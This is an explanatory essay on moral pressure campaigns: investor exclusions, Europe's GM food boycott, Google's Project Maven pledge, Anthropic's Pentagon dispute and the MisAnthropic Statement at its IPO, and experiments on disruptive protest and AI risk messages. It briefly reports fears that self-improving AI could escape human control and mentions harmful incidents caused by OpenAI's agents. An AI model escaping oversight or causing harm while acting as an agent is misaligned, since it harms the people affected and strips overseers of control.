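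In 2025 several large investors loosened their rules on excluding companies. Allianz Global Investors, a German asset manager, stopped excluding some makers of nuclear and conventional weapons from a large group of its sustainable funds. The asset management arm of the Swiss bank UBS dropped a similar rule on conventional weapons. That November, Norway's parliament suspended new ethical exclusions by the government pension fund, pending a commission's review of the guidelines in 2026. Norwegian politicians were worried more about having to sell shares in American technology companies, whose services Israel uses, than about weapons.

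The funds mostly did not readmit makers of cluster munitions. The European Commission drew the same distinction in June 2025, when it proposed that sustainability rules should single out only "prohibited weapons", meaning landmines, cluster munitions, and biological and chemical weapons. The list excludes nuclear weapons, although a treaty bans them too. Most EU governments have joined the treaties on the four listed weapons, but very few have joined the nuclear one. Investors seem to follow the law their own governments accept, and when fear of Russia made defense respectable again, funds readmitted makers of weapons that those governments had never renounced.

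### Why supermarkets dropped genetically modified food

The boycott of genetically modified (GM) food in Europe is a stronger example of companies giving way to moral pressure, because a profitable industry lost most of the European market within about three years. In the mid-1980s most Europeans had not heard of genetic modification, and activists who questioned its safety got little attention. From 1996 the British supermarkets Sainsbury's and Safeway stocked a cheap, clearly labeled purée made from GM tomatoes, and it sold well.

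Public opposition then rose quickly between 1996 and 1999, from 46 to 65 percent in France, 51 to 81 percent in Greece and 33 to 51 percent in Britain. Campaigners called the products "Frankenfoods", a word that made eating them seem like a violation of nature. Their protests were small, but newspapers covered them eagerly. In one protest, activists dressed as superheroes occupied the offices of Monsanto, the leading maker of GM seed.

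In March 1998 Iceland, a British frozen-food chain, said it would remove GM ingredients from its own-brand products. By spring 1999 the other big supermarkets had followed, as had the British arms of Unilever and Nestlé. GM tomato purée also disappeared from the shelves. Retailers were easier to persuade than Monsanto would have been, because they could buy ordinary soya and maize instead, and each chain that switched made the others look careless. Shoppers gave up almost nothing, since GM food was at best slightly cheaper. GM techniques in medicine, where patients could see a benefit, met much less opposition.

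The campaigners against GM food were also lucky in their timing. In March 1996 the British government admitted that mad cow disease had probably spread to people, after years of assuring the public that beef was safe. The first shipments of GM crops reached Europe the same year, and in February 1997 scientists announced that they had cloned Dolly the sheep. Neither mad cow disease nor Dolly had anything to do with GM food, but they left people suspicious of scientists and regulators who told them not to worry. Nobody can say how well the campaigners' slogans would have worked without mad cow disease.

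Governments added to the pressure. Several European countries banned GM crops in 1997, before any supermarket acted, even though the EU had approved them. From 1999 ministers blocked new approvals for several years, and strict labeling rules followed. The EU let individual countries hold out, so campaigners needed to win over only a few to stop new approvals across the EU. Monsanto spent $5 million on one European advertising campaign in 1998, but it didn't reverse the trend.

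The change has mostly lasted. In 2018 European farmers grew GM crops on about 0.1 million hectares, compared with more than 70 million in the United States. The retailers have relaxed their policies only where customers couldn't see the difference. In 2013 Tesco, Sainsbury's, Marks & Spencer and the Co-op stopped promising that their chickens had eaten only non-GM feed, saying that suppliers could no longer guarantee enough of it.

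AI companies would be harder to boycott because many of their customers use the product every day and would notice losing it, and businesses that have rebuilt their work around it can't replace it with an ordinary substitute.

### Google and the weapons pledge

In 2017 Google began helping the Pentagon with Project Maven, which used AI to pick out objects in drone video. When employees found out, more than 3,000 signed a letter to the chief executive in the spring of 2018 saying that Google "should not be in the business of war", and about a dozen resigned. That June, Google told staff that it would not renew the contract when it ran out the following year. It then published principles that included a promise not to develop AI for weapons, or for surveillance that violated international norms.

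The pressure came from employees Google could not easily replace, when every large technology company was competing for them. The contract was small, reportedly worth $9 million at first, though managers had hoped it would lead to much bigger ones. Outside campaigners supported the employees, but the threat of more engineers leaving mattered most.

Other contractors took over Maven after Google left, and the data analysis company Palantir became the most important of them. The protest had led Google to withdraw, but it did not limit what the Pentagon could do.

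Google's restraint did not last either. In 2022 it became one of four companies sharing a Pentagon cloud computing contract worth up to $9 billion. In April 2024 it fired about 50 employees after sit-ins against its work for the Israeli government, whereas in 2018 it had given way to employee protests. The tech labor market had weakened by then, and Google had laid off 12,000 people the year before. In February 2025 the company removed the pledge on weapons and surveillance from its AI principles. Executives Demis Hassabis and James Manyika defended the change by saying that countries were competing for leadership in AI and that democracies should lead.

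No treaty or law required Google to keep the promise, so the company could drop it at any time. Labeling rules and hostile customers held the supermarkets to their decision for decades, while Google's promise depended on the bargaining power of one group of employees, which declined. A pledge can still be useful while it lasts, because employees can quote it.

### When the government pushes the other way

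In early 2026 Anthropic asked the Pentagon for assurances that the military would not use its Claude models for fully autonomous weapons or for mass surveillance of Americans. Officials refused to accept any restrictions. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth then declared the company a supply-chain risk, a label meant for suppliers whose products an enemy might use to sabotage or spy on American forces. Techdirt's *Anthropic's Statement To The 'Department Of War' Reads Like A Hostage Note* (2026) called the policy behind the punishment "modest ethical guidelines".

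Anthropic's leaders chose these limits without being shamed into them, although the stigma that campaigners had tried to attach to killer robots probably made the choice easier to explain. The pressure came from the state, which had stronger tools than any campaign. A defense secretary can, in one order, end the government's own purchases and demand that contractors who want to keep their military work stop buying too, while campaigners can ask people to think less of a company and hope that some of them stop buying. Other AI companies could also see what they might lose by refusing.

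Anthropic has not given up its limits. *Anthropic CEO阿莫代：AI指数级增长中的安全红线与文明契约* (虎嗅网, 2026) summarizes a June interview in which chief executive Dario Amodei said the company still took part in defense projects within those limits and that humans had to stay in the loop.

Anthropic has had mixed results in court. In August a federal court in California found that one designation was unconstitutional retaliation for the company's speech. On September 25 a federal appeals court voted two to one to uphold a parallel designation, which the Pentagon had issued under a different law. The majority accepted the government's argument that Anthropic's ability to influence its own models was a security risk, as the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer explains in *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026). On October 13 Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case, according to The Next Web's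 *Anthropic asks the full appeals court to rehear its Pentagon case* (2026). The ruling still stood in mid-November.

If that reasoning stands, it could discourage other companies from making pledges like Google's. A supplier that wants to enforce limits on military use of its AI has to keep some control over the system after selling it, and the judges treated that control as the danger.

Anthropic warned potential shareholders in its IPO prospectus that its position on AI safety could bring "heightened scrutiny, political backlash, or disproportionate regulatory action" (Stanciuc, 2026, *Anthropic IPO filing warns of ‘political backlash’ over AI safety*). Three weeks later, a different group of critics attacked the company for not being cautious enough about AI.

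### The MisAnthropic Statement

On November 18, 2026, the day before Anthropic's shares began trading, the Center for AI Safety published *The MisAnthropic Statement*. It is three sentences long, and the last begins "Anthropic is not a safe AI company". The signatories accuse Anthropic of warning that self-improving AI could escape human control while racing to build it first. They also say it has "quietly weakened its safety pledges" and uses its reputation for safety to win over investors, employees and the public.

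Constantin (2026) sets out the organizers' evidence in *‘Not a safe AI company’: MisAnthropic Statement targets Anthropic*. Anthropic had presented self-improving AI to investors as one of its main advantages, and in February it had dropped its commitment to pause on its own. The organizers also say it lobbied to weaken AI safety bills.

Unlike most pause campaigns, the statement named one company, Anthropic, and attacked what distinguished it from the others. It compared what Anthropic said about danger with what it did, the same kind of argument campaigners had used against Britain's bomblets. OpenAI's agents had caused worse incidents that summer, but OpenAI had less of a reputation for caution to lose.

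Nearly 90 people signed at first, including the founders of PauseAI and ControlAI, Nobel laureates and three winners of the Fields Medal in mathematics. Two well-known accelerationists, who want AI built as fast as possible, also signed. "People in this coalition disagree on almost everything," said Dan Hendrycks, who runs the Center for AI Safety.

The signatories could agree partly because of the statement's wording, which accuses Anthropic of lobbying for "self-serving regulation". An accelerationist could take that to mean that Anthropic wanted too many rules, while the organizers complained that it had fought for weaker ones. Some signatories also work for, or have founded, other AI companies and might gain if Anthropic's reputation suffered. Because the signatories held such different views, the charge of hypocrisy was harder to dismiss as the complaint of one faction, but they would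 probably not support the same remedy.

### An offer that had already sold out

The organizers released their statement on the day when the most investors would be paying attention, but by then most of the big ones had already decided whether to buy. Anthropic had planned to sell about 825 million shares. According to 凤凰网's *全球史上最大IPO今晚敲钟！诺奖图灵奖得主联名反对* (2026), a Chinese news report, institutions asked for nearly seven times the shares on offer, so the company raised both the price and the number of shares. It set the final terms on the day the statement appeared.

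| Stage | Price per share | What it meant |
|---|---|---|
| Original range | $70 to $78 | About 825 million shares planned |
| Final price, November 18 | $83 | 980 million shares sold for $81.3 billion, the largest public offering ever |
| First trade, November 19 | $111.50 | 34 percent above the offer price |
| Highest price that day | $114.99 | Company worth more than $2 trillion |
| Close | Just over $97 | 17 percent above the offer price |

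*Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* (CBS News, 2026) gives the opening and highest prices, and *Anthropic shares close 17% above IPO price* (Stan, 2026) gives the closing price.

Demand was so far above supply that more than four-fifths of the orders would have had to disappear before Anthropic was left with unsold shares. Even in the unlikely event that a three-sentence statement on a website scared off half of the institutions, plenty of buyers would have remained. *Anthropic begins trading on Nasdaq in record-breaking IPO* (Revell, 2026) reports that Anthropic had also set aside up to 20 percent of the offer for small investors. These investors had hardly any time to read the statement and change their minds.

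The first day's price is almost as uninformative. Newly listed shares often jump, because banks tend to set the offer price low enough to sell everything. Stan notes that Anthropic's shares also rose on a day when worries about AI pushed the main American indexes to seven-month lows. Without the statement, the shares might have closed a little higher or at the same price. Protesters stood outside the company's San Francisco headquarters at the time, and we can't tell what difference they made either.

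A better test would be whether the company finds it harder to raise money later, when there are fewer eager buyers. Even then, shareholders who came to agree with the statement would have little power over the company. 凤凰网 reports that one special share, held through a company the founders own, carries 50.1 percent of the votes. Google and Amazon together own more than a quarter of Anthropic, but their shares carry no votes. An unhappy shareholder can sell, as Norway's pension fund did with Textron, but that leaves the company's decisions unchanged.

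### What came after, and how Anthropic defends itself

*AISN #86*, the organizers' newsletter, reported that the statement had more than 1,000 signatories by November 24 (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026). The signatures show that the campaign drew attention, which is the easiest kind of result to get. Political pressure on Anthropic was growing for other reasons. Democrats had won control of both houses of Congress for the coming year, and in October Senator Elizabeth Warren had written to Amodei that the listing could bring volatility and risk into the financial system. A rule that addressed her concern might do nothing about self-improving AI.

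The statement may matter more to the people Anthropic hires and works with. Hendrycks, who was promoting the statement, said that many AI safety organizations privately agreed with it but did not sign because they feared offending Anthropic and losing future funding. He named no organizations, so the claim is hard to check. If it is true, fear of losing funding kept the groups best placed to judge Anthropic's safety work from criticizing the company, and the stigma would have to overcome that fear before it could spread among them.

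Anthropic had defended itself against the main charges before the statement appeared. It had justified dropping its pause commitment by arguing that stopping would not help if other companies continued, and in September a spokesperson told City AM that the company wanted a "lawful, verifiable way" for the whole industry to pace the release of powerful models. Both answers are what Adler-Nissen calls rejection, because Anthropic accepts that AI is dangerous and that companies should be careful but denies that racing makes it careless.

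Nate Soares, one of the signatories, challenged that defense the day the shares began trading. In *Anthropic is not living up to its ideals* (So8res, 2026), he said he had no confident answer on whether it is right to build a dangerous technology because others would build it less safely. But he argued that anyone who does so must also do everything possible to change the circumstances that seem to require it, and that Anthropic does not.

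Soares's complaint is partly about candor. In September, television interviewer Anderson Cooper asked Amodei whether he earnestly believed that AI could kill all humans. By Soares's account, Amodei changed the subject to Coxon, saying that the researcher's concerns were not mainly about Anthropic, which Coxon denied almost immediately. Amodei came closest to answering when he said the "chance that things go wrong" was "not all that high". 虎嗅网 reports that in the June interview Amodei had put the chance that AI would cause civilization to collapse at 10 to 25 percent.

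## What do experiments show about moral condemnation and disruptive protest?

Nobody can isolate the effect of a real campaign such as the statement against Anthropic, so experimenters randomly assign some people to read about a protest and compare their answers with those of people who did not. Most of these experiments concern climate and animal rights protests, and very few concern AI. Nearly all the experiments measure opinions, not the conduct of governments or companies.

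### The activist's dilemma

Feinberg, Willer and Kovacheff (2020), in *The activist's dilemma*, ran six experiments on extreme protest, which they defined as protest that observers see as harmful to others, highly disruptive, or both. The experiments had 3,399 participants in total, according to the psychology news site Psyciencia. The protesters belonged to movements on the left and the right, including campaigns for animal rights, against Donald Trump and against abortion, and some blocked highways or vandalized property.

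In six experiments by Feinberg and colleagues, participants gave less support to movements that used more extreme tactics. In five of the six, they also became less favorable to the cause itself, and their own politics made little difference. The researchers concluded that observers judged the extreme actions immoral, identified less with the activists as people like themselves, and therefore supported the movement less. This is a problem for stigma campaigns, because extreme tactics can bring moral condemnation on the activists when they want it directed at their target.

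Tactics that reduce popular support can also attract publicity, which creates a dilemma for activists. Activists may also misjudge how these tactics affect support. In *Extreme protest tactics reduce popular support for social movements*, an earlier version of the research, self-identified activists were willing to use extreme tactics because they believed these would win popular support.

### How a disliked group can help a moderate one

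A movement's radical groups can change how people see its moderate ones, for better or worse. Sociologists call this the radical flank effect. Simpson, Willer and Feinberg (2022) tested it in *Radical flanks of social movements can increase support for moderate factions*, with online experiments on animal rights (1,116 participants) and climate change (1,656 participants).

In the animal rights version, some participants first read about a group that held peaceful marches, while others read that the group blocked traffic, threw blood and entrails over meat trucks, and in some cases advocated violence against farmers. Everyone then read the same description of a moderate group.

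The radical tactics cut support for the radical group from 3.94 to 2.99 on a seven-point scale. Support for the moderate group rose from 5.01 to 5.25, a gain about a quarter the size of the radical group's loss. In the climate experiment, support for the moderate group rose from 69 to 73 on a 100-point scale, and willingness to attend its events or sign its petitions rose from 49 to 53. Participants saw the moderates as less radical by comparison and identified with them more.

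Both findings can therefore be true, because they concern different groups. The figures below are invented to show how.

| Invented example | Both groups march peacefully | Group A blocks roads |
|---|---|---|
| People who support Group A | 40% | 30% |
| People who support Group B | 50% | 53% |

A researcher would report a loss of ten points when asking only about Group A, but a gain of three when asking only about Group B. Whether the movement is better off depends on which group lawmakers listen to.

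Some conflict between the two papers remains. Feinberg and colleagues usually found less support for the cause as well, while Simpson and colleagues found no loss of support for climate policy. Simpson and colleagues acknowledge that their design favored a positive effect, because participants read about the two groups within minutes of each other. With more time in between, people might have remembered only that climate activists throw stones at cars.

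Simpson and colleagues also varied what the first group demanded. Some participants read that it wanted to end all human use of animals or to stop burning fossil fuels within a year. These demands made the group itself less popular, but only radical tactics significantly raised support for the moderates.

### Just Stop Oil and Friends of the Earth

In November 2022 the British group Just Stop Oil spent a week blocking the M25, the motorway around London. Ostarek, Simpson and colleagues (2024), in *Radical Climate Protests Linked to Increases in Public Support for Moderate Organizations*, used the blockade to look for a radical flank effect outside the laboratory. Social Change Lab, a protest research group, learned the dates in advance and commissioned YouGov to survey the same people before and after. Of the 1,741 people who answered the first survey, 1,415 also answered the second.

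Support for Friends of the Earth, a long-established environmental group, rose from 50.3 to 52.9 percent. People who became more aware of Just Stop Oil over those two weeks also tended to become more favorable to Friends of the Earth. The estimated link between awareness of Just Stop Oil and support for climate policies was slightly negative but not statistically significant.

The UN climate conference COP27 began the day before the blockade and lasted almost two weeks. Social Change Lab accepts that the conference may explain why overall support for Friends of the Earth rose. It bases its case for a flank effect on the narrower link between greater awareness of Just Stop Oil and greater support for Friends of the Earth. Taken at face value, that link accounts for only about a third of the average rise in support. There was also no comparison group, since more than nine in ten respondents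 said they had heard of Just Stop Oil. People who followed the news more closely that fortnight could have become both more aware of Just Stop Oil and more supportive of Friends of the Earth.

### Newer experiments

Researchers have since run larger tests, mostly in Europe, with results that agree on only one point. For the preprint *Extreme Protest Tactics Reduce Support for the Climate Movement*, researchers assigned a representative sample of 8,001 French citizens to read about a peaceful march, an office occupation, a transport blockade, damage to infrastructure, or no protest.

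In *Worth the Risk?*, Joly, Wagner and Carstens (2025) tried to isolate the effect of blocking a street. Their 1,698 German participants read a news report about climate activists at the transport ministry in Berlin. In one version the activists stood in a park beside the building, and in the others they blocked the adjacent street. The sample was left-leaning and two-thirds male, but the results were similar in the groups it underrepresented. *How Confrontational Protest Shapes Public Opinion* (Saldivia Gonzatti, Schürmann and colleagues, 2026) reports two surveys and two experiments, also conducted in Germany.

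Jarren Nylund and colleagues compared a rally with a blockade that included spray paint, first with 178 Australian students and then with 511 people in Britain, according to Anthropocene's *The backlash paradox of radical climate protests* (2025). Clara Vandeweerdt gave some participants an article about a blocked Danish motorway or an interrupted snooker match in Britain and gave the rest none, according to the University of Copenhagen's *The Paradox of Climate Protest* (2025). Vandeweerdt's *Disruptive environmental activism (2023–2025) had mixed but mainly positive effects* reports preliminary results from a larger British trial, in which 2,573 people each read one of 100 real news articles and 649 read none.

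| Study | The protesters or their movement | The cause or policy |
|---|---|---|
| French preprint | Less support, and least for the most extreme tactics; no gain for a moderate group | Less support for climate policies |
| Joly and colleagues | Support for the action fell from 8.0 to 5.9 out of 11; no change for other groups | No change in support for the demands |
| Saldivia Gonzatti and colleagues | Less sympathy, especially on the left | No change |
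| Nylund, in Anthropocene | Less support for the group, but not for the wider movement | More concern and more intention to act |
| Vandeweerdt, in the University of Copenhagen release | Not reported | Climate 10 to 19 percent likelier to be named as a major issue, but less support for the specific demand |
| Vandeweerdt, British trial | Fewer people call themselves environmentalists | Slightly more support for three policies |

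Disruption consistently reduced sympathy for the protesters. Its effect on support for the cause ranged from a decrease in France to a small increase in Britain. The flank effect did not appear in France or in Joly's German experiment. The French participants read about more destructive acts than the German ones, which might explain part of the difference. The Danish result is the most worrying for campaigners with a precise demand, because participants who read about activists blocking a road to stop new motorways became more likely to support new motorways, even though they also came to see climate change as more important.

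The University of Hamburg's *How (radical) protest affects publics* summarizes a 2025 review by Chamberlain and Madsen, which found that radical groups can help or harm moderate ones and that harm seems more likely when the radicals are violent.

### What an answer given minutes later cannot show

Most of these experiments have every participant read about a protest, but in real life most protests go unnoticed. James Ozden, who worked on the Just Stop Oil study, argues in a critique of Feinberg and colleagues that this design removes the main advantage of radical tactics, which is media coverage.

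His objection holds only if coverage wins over more people than it alienates. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that a march reaches one million people and wins over one in 100 of them, while a blockade reaches 30 million and wins over one in 1,000. The march gains 10,000 supporters and the blockade gains 30,000. If the blockade instead turns one viewer in 1,000 against the cause, the same coverage creates 30,000 opponents.

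*Assessing claims of counterproductivity of Just Stop Oil's civil disobedience* (Berglund, Davis and Finnerty, 2026) followed the group over three years, rather than the few minutes of a short experiment. Just Stop Oil got far more British press coverage than Greenpeace, Friends of the Earth or Extinction Rebellion, but it could not control what the coverage was about. A news database filed the articles under civil unrest more often than any other subject, and the Daily Mail used the term "eco-zealots" in almost a third of its articles on the group.

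Berglund and colleagues concluded that Just Stop Oil had not turned the public or policymakers against cutting emissions to net zero, and had forced politicians to address new oil and gas licenses. They could not determine whether it had hurt the wider climate movement or encouraged the state to punish protest more harshly. Courts sentenced five of its activists to between four and five years in prison. The group stopped its disruptive protests in March 2025, saying it had won its demand for a ban on new licenses. The campaign did not prevent the ban, but may not have caused it.

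Natural experiments come closer to measuring real behavior. Rain reduces protest turnout but is unrelated to local politics, so researchers can compare places where it rained with places that stayed dry. *Do Protests Work?*, a critical review of this research, lists positive effects for Black Lives Matter protests, the Women's March and Earth Day. These were mostly large, nonviolent events, so the results provide little evidence about the effects of a few people gluing themselves to a road.

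Public opinion may also be the wrong thing to measure. Young and Thomas-Walters (2024), in *What the climate movement's debate about disruption gets wrong*, argue that it matters more whether a tactic disrupts decision-makers. If they are right, a tactic could lose popularity and still work. Thomas-Walters, a researcher and Extinction Rebellion activist, also helped write a review of 50 recent studies, described by Grist, that found no sign that climate protest backfires. The French experiment is hard to reconcile with that conclusion.

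Some evidence suggests that disruption can move opponents toward a deal. In *Evidence for the Effectiveness of Large-Scale Disruptive Protests*, Shuman, Cohen-Eick and colleagues surveyed 1,004 people four times during the 2023 protests against judicial reform in Israel. As the protests became more disruptive, weak opponents grew more willing to support negotiation and compromise, while strong opponents did not. The study could not assign protests at random, and its findings may not apply to movements that can gather only a few hundred people, since these protests filled the streets for months.

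### When outsiders condemn a government

Research on shaming governments mostly concerns human rights, and it suggests that people care a good deal about who is accusing them. The political scientist Jack Snyder argued in 2020 that foreign shaming can feel like an attack on a nation's standing. Citizens then respond with anger and solidarity, and leaders already hostile to the norm can present themselves as defenders of the nation. Events in Austria in 2000 roughly followed this pattern.

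In *Hostile Forces* (2022), Jamie Gruffydd-Jones examines how the Chinese authorities handle foreign criticism. They censor much of it but publicize some, particularly when it comes from a rival such as the United States and they can portray it as an attempt to hold China back. His survey experiments suggest that such criticism can make citizens more defensive about their country's record. The authorities' willingness to publicize it implies that they do not expect it to embarrass them.

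Criticism from friends works differently because the target has a relationship to lose. Rochelle Terman and Erik Voeten (2018) examined the UN's Universal Periodic Review, in which governments comment on one another's human rights records. Governments accepted recommendations from friends and allies more often than substantively identical ones from states with weaker ties, but states were also more lenient with their partners. In *The Geopolitics of Shaming* (2023), Terman argues that rivals condemn freely but have little influence, while friends are reluctant to use the influence they have.

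A government can easily accept a recommendation at the UN and then not act on it. Criticism from friendly countries can also be received badly, as when Austria's European partners sanctioned it. But foreign criticism does not always backfire. David Davis, Amanda Murdie and Coty Steinmetz found in 2012 that criticism by international human rights organizations was associated with people having a more negative view of human rights conditions in their own country.

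This may help explain why Britain gave way on cluster munitions while Russia ignored the same campaign. Norway, Ireland and much of the British press were condemning the weapon, and the British government wanted their good opinion. But the two countries' military reasons also differed, so the comparison doesn't isolate the influence of these critics.

### Experiments on AI risk messages

Researchers have run few experiments on how people respond to warnings about AI. In the largest study, Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi (2025) tested the common complaint that talk of extinction distracts people from present harms such as biased software. Across three experiments, they showed 10,800 people headlines about AI's catastrophic risks, immediate harms or benefits. Headlines about catastrophe raised concern about catastrophe but did not reduce concern about immediate harms, which worried people much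 more to begin with.

*Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (Kestin and Soares, 2026) reports surveys of people at a Harvard book talk in March 2026. The speaker was Nate Soares, who co-wrote the study and later signed the statement against Anthropic. He spoke for about 13 minutes, then answered Greg Kestin's questions and counterarguments for about 35 minutes before the audience joined in. Of about 180 people present, 89 completed the surveys both before and after the event.

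Respondents on average put the chance that AI would cause human extinction, or something similarly severe and permanent, at 50.5 percent beforehand and 56.9 percent afterward, assuming companies carried on largely unimpeded. The median rose from 50 to 70 percent, but that exaggerates the change, because respondents chose from broad ranges and the median respondent moved up by one range. Fifty-four of the 89 did not change their answer. Newcomers changed their estimates most. Nine of the 15 who knew a little about the subject raised their estimate, and none lowered it. None of the ten self-described experts raised theirs, and two lowered it.

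The audience had chosen to attend a talk on the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, and its starting estimate was already far above the 5 percent typical among AI researchers in a 2023 survey. With no comparison group, the study can't rule out that some people gave the answer they thought the speaker wanted. Kestin and Soares show at most that an hour of calm argument may persuade interested newcomers. Neither they nor Hoes and Gilardi tested a moral accusation, a demand for a pause, or a protest.

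### Does protest discredit AI moderates?

People who worry about AI disagree over whether pause protests help or harm those who work quietly with officials and companies. Social Change Lab published its results on a forum for effective altruists partly because the post's author had noticed "quite a lot of skepticism" there toward radical tactics, which might "taint a certain field". PauseAI's organizers think that politicians need to see that voters care, and that private briefings cannot show them this.

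Part of the argument depends on confusing different kinds of protest. PauseAI's marches are legal and peaceful, and Saldivia Gonzatti and colleagues found that such demonstrations raised sympathy for a movement. The experiments that found backlash studied protests more like Stop AI's blockade of OpenAI's doors. In Nylund's experiments, people judged protesters no more kindly for targeting an oil company than for targeting shoppers, so blocking a company rather than the public may not have spared Stop AI a backlash.

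Climate research gives little support to the fear that radicals will discredit moderates. The moderates in those studies gained a little or were unaffected. But climate moderates are easier to tell apart from radicals than AI moderates are, partly because groups like Friends of the Earth were already well known when Just Stop Oil began. Social Change Lab suggests the flank effect may work best in large movements for this reason. Few voters could distinguish PauseAI from Stop AI, or either of them from a safety research institute.

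Simpson and colleagues warn that opponents can weaken the effect, or even reverse it, by persuading the public that the radicals and moderates are one group. A White House adviser treated them as one group when blaming "doomers" in general for the firebombing of Sam Altman's house. Simpson and colleagues expect moderates to strengthen the contrast if they publicly separate themselves from radicals. Holly Elmore did this when she expelled Stop AI's future founders from PauseAI, though reporters may not mention the expulsion.

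Some advocates hope that extreme demands, such as the Sanders bill's ban on superintelligence, will make modest rules look reasonable. Simpson and colleagues' evidence counts against this, since a radical demand did not significantly increase support for the moderate group. However, their participants were members of the public with nothing at stake. An executive who expects a ban to pass has a practical reason to accept a milder rule, whatever the public thinks.

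The moderates mainly worry about losing their access to officials and companies, which voters don't control. The participants in all of these protest experiments were ordinary citizens or students. None of the experiments tested whether a blockade makes a minister's adviser less willing to meet a safety researcher.
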